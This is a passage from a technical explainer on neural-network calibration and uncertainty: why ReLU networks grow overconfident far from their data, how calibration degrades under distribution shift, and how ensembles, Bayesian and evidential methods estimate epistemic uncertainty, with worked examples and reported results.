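With $T=2$, the prediction at $x=2$ is already 10 percentage points too low, while the confidence at $x=10$ is still 0.99995. A temperature of 49 lowers the confidence at $x=10$ to 60 per cent, but it also moves the correct predictions for familiar inputs close to 50 per cent, and the confidence at $x=100$ is still 98 per cent. Dividing the logit by a constant makes it rise more slowly with $x$, but it still rises without limit.

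### ReLU networks far from the data

A deep network can bend the line many times, but the number of bends is finite in the many networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) worked out what this implies for confidence in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

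Start from an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are only finitely many of them, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\, v_k\!\cdot x+a_k$$

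where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ are the same throughout the region. Let $k$ be the class with the largest value of $v_k\cdot x$. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence in this class is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}\exp\!\big(-[\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+a_k-a_j]/T\big)}$$

Every product $(v_k-v_j)\cdot x$ is positive, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches 1. This happens at any finite temperature $T$. Doubling $T$ only means the input has to be roughly twice as far out to reach the same confidence. Declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high.

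The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no region gives two classes the same vector $v$. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a trained network. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling all fit the theorem's assumptions, but the attention layers of a transformer do not, because they are not piecewise linear.

The softmax function does not cause this result. Hein and colleagues also consider radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions and the logits approach zero, so softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. This is the desired behaviour, but nobody had a comparable guarantee for a class of deep networks.

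The theorem relies on multiplying inputs by a large factor, which is a problem for images because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much scaling is needed in practice. They multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor $\alpha$ until the network was 99.9 per cent confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values. Depending on the training data, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95 per cent. So the mechanism also produces high confidence on meaningless images within the valid pixel range, though only for images constructed for that purpose.

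### Different inputs with the same features

An unfamiliar input that isn't far away in this sense can also get high confidence. A classifier computes its logits from the features in its penultimate layer. If the earlier layers discard whatever distinguishes an unfamiliar input from a familiar one, both get the same logits, and any calibration map gives them the same confidence. For example, a network can tell lemons from limes by colour alone, but if it keeps only the colour, it will give a yellow rubber duck the features of a lemon.

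This is usually called feature collapse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with a small experiment in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from an empty part of the plane ended up in the same place as one of the clusters.

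Their remedy is to limit how much the network may distort distances. For a feature extractor $f$ and any two inputs, they want

$$K_L\, d(x,x')\;\le\; d\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\;\le\; K_U\, d(x,x')$$

with positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower bound prevents collapse, since inputs that differ must have features that differ. The upper bound keeps a small change in the input from causing a large jump in the features. In the two-cluster experiment, a network built to respect such limits kept the empty region separate from the clusters.

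A larger test measured how well models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones of house numbers. The score was the probability that a random house-number image received a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance level. One method scored 0.498 without the distance constraint and 0.959 with it, and a second scored 0.876 without it and 0.958 with it. All four models classified the CIFAR-10 photographs with about 94 to 96 per cent accuracy, so accuracy did not reveal that one of them could not recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the constrained and unconstrained networks also had different architectures.

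It is less clear how common feature collapse is in ordinary classifiers. The proof that training encourages it concerns deep kernel learning, which feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In the standard networks that Perez-Lebel and colleagues examined, the features had kept at least some of the relevant differences. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that where collapse occurs, it also affects methods that use distances between features to detect unfamiliar inputs.

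### Confidence often falls, but not far enough

Networks are not usually highly confident on unfamiliar images, although high confidence far from the training data is possible. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly strange inputs. To measure strangeness, they trained a small model to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to a constant, the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, this constant gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes would get 10 per cent.

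Kang and colleagues traced this to weaker activations in the later layers of their networks. Unfamiliar images produced weaker activations than familiar ones because their patterns matched the learned weights less well. The output then depended mostly on the bias terms, which are constants the network adds at each layer regardless of the input. When they set the activations at a late layer to zero, the bias terms alone produced outputs close to the label frequencies.

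This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks. Multiplying an image by a large factor makes the activations stronger, whereas noise, rotation or a different drawing style changes the pattern but leaves pixel values in the usual range. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they do not claim to predict when the drift will occur. The constant can also be a confident prediction. If 95 per cent of the scans in a training set are healthy, a network that reverts to label frequencies will be 95 per cent confident that a scan unlike any in that set is healthy.

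Confidence may fall and still be much too high. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of a network that correctly classified 91 per cent of its CIFAR-10 test photographs, and compared it with a network they had trained to be unsure about noise. Half of the second network's training images were noise, adjusted to make the network as confident as possible, and the training penalised any confidence on these images above an even split between the classes.

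| Test images | Standard training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

The standard network was less confident about house numbers than about familiar photographs, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But its confidence on house numbers still averaged 80 per cent, which is far too high given that none of its ten classes is a house number. Training with noise eliminated the overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, without lowering accuracy. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show different things.

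### Early tests with altered data

Calibration in the usual sense doesn't apply to an image of a house number when none of the classifier's classes is correct. A blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label, so researchers can check whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied this in a large comparison. They altered the test photographs of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each, giving 80 altered versions of each set. In a dataset of online advertisements, where the model predicts whether a user will click, they replaced some of the categorical values with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. They fitted the temperature on unaltered data. Their ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks,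 which lowers confidence where the networks disagree. The table gives the ECE in per cent. A quarter of the altered versions had an error below the lower quartile, and a quarter above the upper quartile.

| Data | Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
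| ImageNet | Single network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Advertisements | Single network | 4.1 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Advertisements | Temperature scaling | 5.5 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Advertisements | Ensemble of ten | 4.4 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

On photographs, temperature scaling still improved calibration under strong corruption, but much of its benefit was lost. In the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, the remaining calibration error was 18 points or more. The ensemble did better, especially on ImageNet. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals, and an ensemble of five achieved most of the gain, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

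The advertisement results show that findings from photographs may not hold for other kinds of data. Temperature scaling made calibration worse at all three quartiles, and the ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than a single network, although its total squared error was lower. In a test on DNA sequences, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Even for the ensemble, which was the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions made with at least 90 per cent confidence were right.

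### Newer image models and a correction that backfires

The networks in those tests were overconfident even before distribution shift, which made them more so. But it is no longer reasonable to say that neural networks in general are overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) pretrained on many more photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

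ConvNeXt, for instance, had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 0.094, whereas the Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, using calibration maps fitted on the ordinary photographs. In 95 of them, the photographs had one of 19 artificial corruptions at one of five strengths. The other two, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, contained new photographs. Those in ImageNet-V2 were collected later by the original procedure, and those in ImageNet-A were selected because a ResNet misclassifies them.

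Without recalibration, ECE on ImageNet-V2 rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Stronger corruption also raised ECE for the older models and lowered it for the newer ones. All the models became more confident relative to their accuracy, but the newer ones had started out underconfident, so the change improved their calibration. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

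Recalibration sometimes made the newer models' calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth corruption strength and by 0.034 at the fifth. All the other calibration maps that Hekler and colleagues tried, including isotonic regression, also worsened EVA's calibration at these strengths. Recalibration still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

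The direction of the correction is probably the reason. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which sharpens its predictions by scaling up every logit. Suppose a hypothetical two-class model gives every familiar image a logit of 1.2 and every corrupted image a logit of 0.6, and is right on 86 per cent of the familiar images and 63 per cent of the corrupted ones. A temperature of about 2/3 fits the familiar images, and it multiplies every logit by 1.5.

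| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 9 points too low | none |
| Corrupted | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 2 points too high | 8 points too high |

The extra confidence was unnecessary on the corrupted images, because the drop in accuracy had already closed the gap between accuracy and confidence. For an overconfident model, the temperature is above 1 and the correction lowers confidence. Distribution shift usually makes such a model even more overconfident, so the correction is still in the right direction but too small. This would explain why recalibration still helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

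The newer models are still a reasonable choice, because their ECE under severe shifts stayed below that of the older models even with the harmful correction. But a low ECE after recalibration on familiar data is no evidence that the same temperature will improve calibration on other data, and it can even make calibration there worse.

New architectures are not always underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, the old pattern returned, with calibration error rising along with classification error. They suspect that the good results on ImageNet come from pretraining on a vast number of similar photographs, which nobody has for skin lesions. Their study did not test this or separate the effect of pretraining from other possible causes, such as data augmentation and regularisation.

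### Pretraining, ensembles and unrelated images

Artificial corruptions are convenient for testing, but a hospital is more likely to encounter a new scanner than sudden digital noise. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains, chest X-rays from another population and wildlife photographs from new locations. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images.

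The fine-tuned models were considerably better calibrated under shift, whichever calibration map Roschewitz and colleagues applied. In a further test, they attributed the advantage to pretraining rather than to the foundation models' larger size. This agrees with what Hekler and colleagues suspected about ImageNet. The benefit also extends to medical images, where pretraining reduced the calibration error but did not remove it.

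Ensembles of three models also improved calibration on familiar data and under shift. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, but applying it to the average gave a lower ECE on familiar data in five of the eight tasks. Sharpening may again be the cause. Averaging calibrated models lowers confidence wherever they disagree, so the average tends to be underconfident on familiar data. A temperature fitted to the average corrects this by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

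Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to a calibration set of familiar images. They added about one texture for every ten familiar images. For single models, this improved calibration under distribution shift on all eight datasets, including medical images that look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a recent method designed for distribution shift. When both methods used the textures, the choice of calibration map made no significant difference.

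A plausible explanation is that the models were too confident about the textures, which belonged to none of the classes, and that this raised the fitted temperature. A higher temperature lowers confidence for every input, so it should worsen calibration on familiar inputs, and on several datasets it did. Averaging had already made the ensembles less confident, and adding textures often worsened their calibration under shift, and even more so on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend the textures only for single models.

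Adding unrelated images still produces one temperature for all inputs, so it can only shift the compromise between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In the same study, a method that adjusts the temperature for each input according to its distance from known examples clearly improved results on mammograms but made little difference on many other datasets.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested changes to training. Label smoothing replaces the recorded label with a slightly less certain one, and entropy regularisation rewards spread-out predictions. Among models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, those using both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than the ordinary log loss.

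### Satellite images under cloud

In the most severe of these tests, temperature scaling had practically no effect on average. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied models that classify satellite and aerial images, for example by type of land use. They trained a linear classifier on the features of each of 16 image encoders, keeping the encoders' weights fixed. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They fitted the temperature on 400 clear images per dataset and then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

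On clear images, the satellite and general encoders performed about equally well. The satellite encoders averaged 85 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.034, while the general ones averaged 84 per cent and 0.038. At the third of five cloud strengths, accuracy across all 16 encoders fell to 34 per cent, and nearly all the models were overconfident.

| Encoders | Clear images, ECE | Cloud, before scaling | Cloud, after scaling |
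|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Scaling changed the ECE of individual models by more than the averages suggest. Among the satellite encoders, it lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 and raised DOFA's by 0.043. Swin-Tiny, a general encoder, was the best-calibrated model under this amount of cloud, and scaling raised its ECE by 0.069, from about 0.09 to about 0.16. The encoders' ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, so choosing a model by its calibration on clear images would have been little better than choosing at random.

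Surprisingly, pretraining on satellite images made calibration under shift worse. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less when an image was corrupted, even though the classifiers lost just as much accuracy. If the features hardly change, the logits hardly change either, and confidence stays the same. This resembles feature collapse, but the evidence is a correlation across a small number of encoders that also differ in architecture and training. One of them, Panopticon, had rigid features but was the least prone to confident errors on images whose features had changed a lot.

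Ensembles of five classifiers also helped here, but unevenly. For Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud strength and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. These ensembles were weaker than the ones Ovadia and colleagues tested because all five members used the same fixed encoder and could differ only in the last layer. If the encoder gives a cloudy field the features of a clear one, every member receives those features. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

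Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether confidence could identify the predictions that a person should review. On clear images, discarding the 10 per cent of predictions with the lowest confidence raised the accuracy of the rest. This gain shrank to zero as cloud and sensor noise increased, and for a few models, discarding these predictions slightly lowered accuracy under the strongest corruption.

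## Estimating ignorance from disagreement between models

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble often improves calibration, but it discards the disagreement between members, which can show how poorly the training data determine a prediction. Two networks that both predict 0.5 have the same average as two that predict 0.99 and 0.01. To distinguish these cases, a method has to produce a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over possible values of $p^*(x)$.

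### How models produce second-order predictions

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fitted value for each. Training starts from a prior distribution, chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution, which favours weights that explain the training labels well. Every set of weights $w$ gives its own prediction $q_w(x)$, so a distribution over weights is also a distribution over predictions. The ordinary prediction is the average:

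$$\bar q(x)=\int q_w(x)\,P(w\mid\text{data})\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so Gillis and Trappenberg review ways to approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples that come closer to the true posterior but needs far more computation. Monte Carlo dropout, the simplest method, runs the network several times at prediction time and switches off random units in each run, as ordinary dropout does during training. Variational inference and dropout usually explore only the area around one solution, although a large network has many quite different solutions that fit the same data.

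A deep ensemble finds several of these solutions by training networks with the same architecture and training set from different random starting weights. Each member's prediction counts as one sample from the second-order distribution. Ensembles commonly have five members, which takes five times the compute of a single network. Sharing weights between members uses fewer resources but can make the members too similar to represent different solutions. In BatchEnsemble, the members differ only by small adjustments to common weights, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg they end up computing nearly the same function.

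Evidential networks directly output the parameters of a second-order distribution. With two classes, the network outputs two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, which define a Beta distribution over the probability of the positive class. With more classes, the distribution is a Dirichlet. The mean of the Beta distribution is $a/(a+b)$, and the sum $a+b$ works like a count of observations. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both are 50, the mean is still one half, but the standard deviation is 0.05. The basic design has no mechanism for detecting inputs far from the training data. Prior networks address this by including unfamiliar examples in training, and posterior networks do so by estimating how densely the training data cover the region around an input.

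Other methods measure distance from the training data. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification compares an input's features with a central point for each class, and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty fits a density to the features of the training examples. Both give one number per input rather than a distribution over $p^*$. The Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) comes closer to a full second-order prediction because its last layer gives a Gaussian distribution over the logits, whose variance grows with distance from the training data. All three methods depend on features that preserve distances between inputs, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

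### Two ways to split the uncertainty

Given the predictions of several members, the usual next step is to divide the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the approach based on entropy as arguably the most common. For two classes, the entropy of a prediction $q$ is

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

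It is 1 bit for a prediction of one half and zero for a prediction of 0 or 1. For $M$ members with predictions $q_1,\dots,q_M$ and average $\bar q$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. If one member's probability is correct, this term is how much learning which one would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average. It is zero when all members agree.

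A similar split uses the variance of the outcome, coded as 0 or 1:

$$\underbrace{\bar q(1-\bar q)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m q_m(1-q_m)}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (q_m-\bar q)^2}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}$$

For the two pairs of networks, the results are:

| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Mean variance | Variance between members |
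|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Networks that agree on 0.5 correspond to the fair coin, while networks that disagree correspond almost exactly to the coin with either two heads or two tails.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that both splits are versions of the law of total variance, with different measures of distance between predictions. The entropy version gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. For example, two members that predict 0.01 and 0.11 have the same variance as two that predict 0.45 and 0.55, but about five times the mutual information (0.037 bits against 0.007). Which version is better depends on the use. If the outcome is a rare disease, the difference between 1 and 11 per cent probably matters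 more than the difference between 45 and 55 per cent.

For numerical outcomes, each model in the ensemble predicts a mean and a noise variance. The average of the noise variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

### Uncertain weights and distant inputs

Uncertainty about weights can limit confidence far from the data, where a global temperature fails. Suppose that the slope in the model with logit $2x$ is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The logit at $x$ has mean $2x$ and standard deviation $|x|$, so its uncertainty grows as fast as its mean. The standard probit approximation for the average prediction is

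$$\bar q(x)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}},\qquad z(x)=\frac{2x}{\sqrt{1+\pi x^2/8}}$$

For large $x$, $z(x)$ levels off at $2/\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx3.19$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96.

| Input | Slope fixed at 2 | Uncertain slope | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.881 | 0.845 | 1.18 |
| $x=2$ | 0.982 | 0.924 | 1.60 |
| $x=10$ | 0.999999998 | 0.959 | 6.35 |
| $x=100$ | above 0.999999999 | 0.960 | 62.7 |

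Averaging over slopes has the same effect as dividing the logit by a temperature that rises with distance from the data. By default, SNGP applies this kind of correction by rescaling each input's logits according to their variance.

The exact limit is 0.977, slightly above the approximation. Far from the data, every positive slope gives a prediction close to 1 and every negative slope a prediction close to 0, so the average approaches the probability that the slope is positive. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is therefore epistemic. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the limit would be 0.84.

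Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with showing that even a minimal Bayesian treatment of the last layer reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks. But limiting confidence does not make it correct. If $x$ is a drug dose and a dose of 10 is fatal, the true probability of recovery is zero, while the averaged prediction is still above 95 per cent because the model allows for different slopes but not for a curve that turns down.

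Approximations that need little compute may also lose the effect. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) estimates the variance of a prediction from a single trained network. The method computes how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each weight, then adds up the squares, assuming that all weights are equally uncertain and independent. On small synthetic problems, the rank correlation between its estimates and those from MCMC ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In the slope example, this calculation underestimates the variance far from the data. At $x=10$, a small change in the slope hardly affects a prediction that is already near 1, so the estimated variance is about $4\times10^{-16}$. The actual variance is about 0.02, because a small share of the possible slopes are negative.

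### When all members make the same mistake

All the members of an ensemble can be wrong in the same way. Their average squared error relative to the true probability is

$$\frac1M\sum_m(q_m-p^*)^2=(\bar q-p^*)^2+\frac1M\sum_m(q_m-\bar q)^2$$

Only the last term can be computed without knowing $p^*$. Suppose two members predict 0.88 and 0.92 and the true probability is 0.30. The variance between members is 0.0004, but their average squared error is 0.3604. Members can therefore agree closely however large their error is, although strong disagreement does mean that at least some of them are wrong. Alamri and colleagues derive a more general formula, in which a separate "grounding" term measures the distance between the average prediction and reality.

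The 1,000 fair coins and 1,000 trick coins are an extreme case. If no member of an ensemble can use the serial numbers, all of them will predict 0.5 for every coin. Under both splits, all the uncertainty then counts as noise. The epistemic estimate is zero even for the trick coins, each of which always lands the same way and contributes to the grouping loss.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that this is a general flaw, because methods based on second-order predictions count systematic error as noise in the data. They demonstrate it with networks that predict a mean $\hat f$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$ for a numerical outcome. The usual training loss for one example is

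$$\frac{(y-\hat f)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\hat\sigma^2$$

For a fixed $\hat f$, the expected loss is lowest when $\hat\sigma^2$ equals the expected squared difference between the outcome and the predicted mean. If the true mean is $f$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2$, this gives

$$\hat\sigma^2=\sigma^2+(f-\hat f)^2$$

For instance, if the true mean is 1, the network predicts a mean of 0.6 and the true noise variance is 0.01, the network learns a noise variance of 0.17. About 94 per cent of that is the network's own squared error. If the other members of the ensemble make the same error, they agree on the mean and the epistemic estimate stays near zero.

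Jiménez and colleagues observed this in an ensemble of ten networks trained on their artificial curve. Where the networks missed the rapid oscillations, their noise estimates were too high and their estimates of epistemic uncertainty were low. As the training set grew from 50 to 500 examples, the epistemic estimates fell further, while the noise estimates in those regions remained too high.

Alamri and colleagues found a similar effect in classification, on an artificial problem with a curved boundary between two classes. Networks with only one or two hidden units, trained on 20,000 examples, were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. This excess looked like noise because more data would not have removed it, but it disappeared when the networks had more hidden units.

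### Variance that ensembles leave out

Even when ensemble members share no mistake, their disagreement understates how much the predictions depend on chance. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish procedural variance, which comes from random starting weights and the order of the examples, from data variance, which comes from the random draw of the training set. All members of a deep ensemble use the same training set, so their disagreement includes only procedural variance.

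Jiménez and colleagues measured both kinds by retraining networks on fresh data. For the artificial curve, they drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. They also divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The table compares the total variance of these networks' predictions with the epistemic estimates of several methods. The figures for the artificial curve are for training sets of 100 examples.

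| Method | Artificial curve | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh data | 0.041 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.0106 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | not tested |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.1148 |

On the taxi data, procedural variance accounted for 0.0096 of the total of 0.0129. The deep ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 is close to the procedural variance, as the argument implies. The bootstrap ensemble did no better, although each member trained on a different random 60 per cent of the data, which should have added some data variance.

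Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for ensembles and dropout, but not for every method in the table. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, gave estimates for the artificial curve that were many times too high. Jiménez and colleagues say such Bayesian methods gave high estimates because they failed to learn the curve from so few examples.

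Retraining is also a disputable standard of comparison, because it shows how predictions would vary across datasets someone might have collected, whereas a Bayesian posterior describes what remains unknown given the dataset at hand. The two can differ even when both are calculated exactly. This objection does little to defend deep ensembles, since they approximate the posterior only loosely.

### Larger networks, smaller estimates

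A larger network can fit the same data with a wider range of functions, so its epistemic uncertainty should be higher. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, found the opposite. They trained networks with two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024, on increasing amounts of data. The data were handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. For deep ensembles of ten networks, they counted how often mutual information changed in the expected direction:

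| Change | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data should lower it | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| A smaller network should lower it | 0% | 17% | 15% |

Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks also failed the test of network size almost every time.

Fellaji and colleagues prove that, with the exact posterior, a new training example cannot increase mutual information on average. The expected decrease equals the mutual information between the new label and the label to be predicted, which cannot be negative. When an ensemble's estimate rises with more data, the likely cause is therefore its poor approximation of the posterior, not mutual information itself. The proof doesn't explain the effect of network size, whose exact cause Fellaji and colleagues leave open.

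As a remedy, they train the members to disagree. Each of the ten members slightly favours a different class, as if its training data contained one extra example of that class for every 20 real ones. Plentiful real data outweigh this preference. The estimates then moved in the expected direction in at least 96 per cent of comparisons of either kind, and accuracy stayed about the same. The method guarantees disagreement when there are no data, so its success with more data is partly built in. Results were mixed for recognising unfamiliar images: the average probability of ranking an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one rose from 0.69 to 0.74 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for those trained on digits.

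### What evidential networks learn from labels

One objection to evidential networks is that their training loss has no target for a distribution over $p^*(x)$. A network can learn $p^*(x)$ itself from labels because the expected log loss is lowest at the true probability. But *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* points out that $p^*(x)$ is a single fixed number, so no dataset can contain a sample of different values from which to learn the distribution.

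Several evidential methods therefore average an ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. For squared error, with $\theta$ as a possible value of the probability and $\bar\theta$ as its mean, the result is

$$E\big[(\theta-y)^2\big]=(\bar\theta-y)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Any spread in the distribution raises the loss. Whether a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips or 7,000 times in 10,000, the loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.7. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't make the network less certain when it has less data.

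Adding a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution prevents this collapse. With log loss and the correct weight on the penalty, the distribution that minimizes the total is exactly the Bayesian posterior. But the spread depends on the weight. Starting from a uniform prior, seven heads in ten flips give a standard deviation of 0.13 at the correct weight, 0.05 at a tenth of it, and 0.25 at ten times it. For a coin, Bayes' rule determines the weight, but in an evidential network the developer chooses it.

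Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses which conclude that evidential estimates are meaningful only relative to each other. The estimates could still be useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty, but test results are mixed on whether they even change in the right direction as training data is added. In the experiments of Fellaji and colleagues, mutual information from evidential networks fell with more data in about 90 per cent of comparisons, so a network trained with a penalty can respond to the amount of data. On the artificial curve, however, the evidential estimate rose from 0.003 to 0.013 when the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, while the variance from retraining fell from 0.041 to 0.013.

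### Complete ignorance and mutual information

The remaining dispute is about the measure, and would persist even if a method produced a perfect second-order distribution. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that it should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Mutual information fails this requirement:

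| Belief about $p^*$ | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

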